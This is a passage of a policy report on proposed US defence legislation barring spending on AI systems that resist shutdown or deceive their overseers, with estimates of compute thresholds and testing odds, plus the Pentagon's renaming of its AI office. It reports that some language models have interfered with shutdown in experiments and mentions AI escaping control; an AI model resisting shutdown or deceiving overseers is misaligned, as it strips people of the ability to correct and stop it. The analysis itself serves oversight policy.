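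The amendment would prohibit spending on two overlapping groups of systems. The first is systems that the secretary finds to pose "an unacceptable risk to human control," under a process with defined criteria and a testing protocol. The second, which requires no finding by the secretary, is advanced systems that show the capability to resist shutdown or seriously deceive the people in charge of them, "regardless of whether such resistance or evasion is successful."

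That second prohibition is probably too broad. It applies to any AI trained with more than 10^23 calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 8 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 2.1 trillion tokens, because

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 2.1 × 10^12 ≈ 10^23

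This is a small model by current standards, so the prohibition could apply to most of the language models the department uses. Some language models have already interfered with shutdown in controlled experiments. On a strict reading, one such result might bar a model, even if it obeys in nearly every case.

The result would also depend on how hard anyone looked. Suppose a model resists a stop command once in 10,000 trials. The chance of seeing it happen at least once is

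1 − 0.9999^3,000 = 0.26

in 3,000 trials and 95 percent in 30,000. A supplier that tested its model ten times as thoroughly would be much more likely to lose its contract. It would be better to set a maximum rate of resistance and a minimum number of trials, which the secretary's testing protocol could do. The amendment's definition of the danger is still much clearer than anything in the 2020 principles, because engineers can build a test for "resist shutdown" more easily than for "unintended behavior."

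#### General AI as an enemy capability

Other proposals mention artificial general intelligence but seem to be mostly about rivals. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would create a group of analysts to assess adversaries' progress toward it. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists a proposal to make the department's AI chief responsible for "threats posed by artificial general intelligence." The previous item on the list concerns China's progress toward such AI, so the intended threat is probably a Chinese system under Chinese control, and an off switch on American software would not help against that. The wording could also cover an American system that escapes control.

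### The Super Intelligence Office

In the fall of 2026 the department renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. The new name comes from a general order about vocabulary, which the White House presented on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and job titles, so the name does not by itself indicate a response to the most advanced AI.

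Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities, but under the order the word also covers the truck-finder. According to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, the change does not mark a technical milestone or alter existing rules on AI. It may cause confusion, though, because a future report on the risks of "super intelligence" could be about either systems that people cannot control or software that fills out travel forms.

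As far as is known, the office has the same remit as before. Cameron Stanley, who runs it, called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going," and said existing programs and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner." The announcement, as Vincent describes it, does not give the office a new duty to prevent loss of control in any sense of the term.

Outsiders now know less about who does the work. By late November the office's website listed only Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directed the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and control, and did not provide an updated account of the office's structure. It is unclear where the few people working on Responsible AI now fit, or who outside the operating unit would be responsible for shutting Maven down if it behaved in unintended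 ways.
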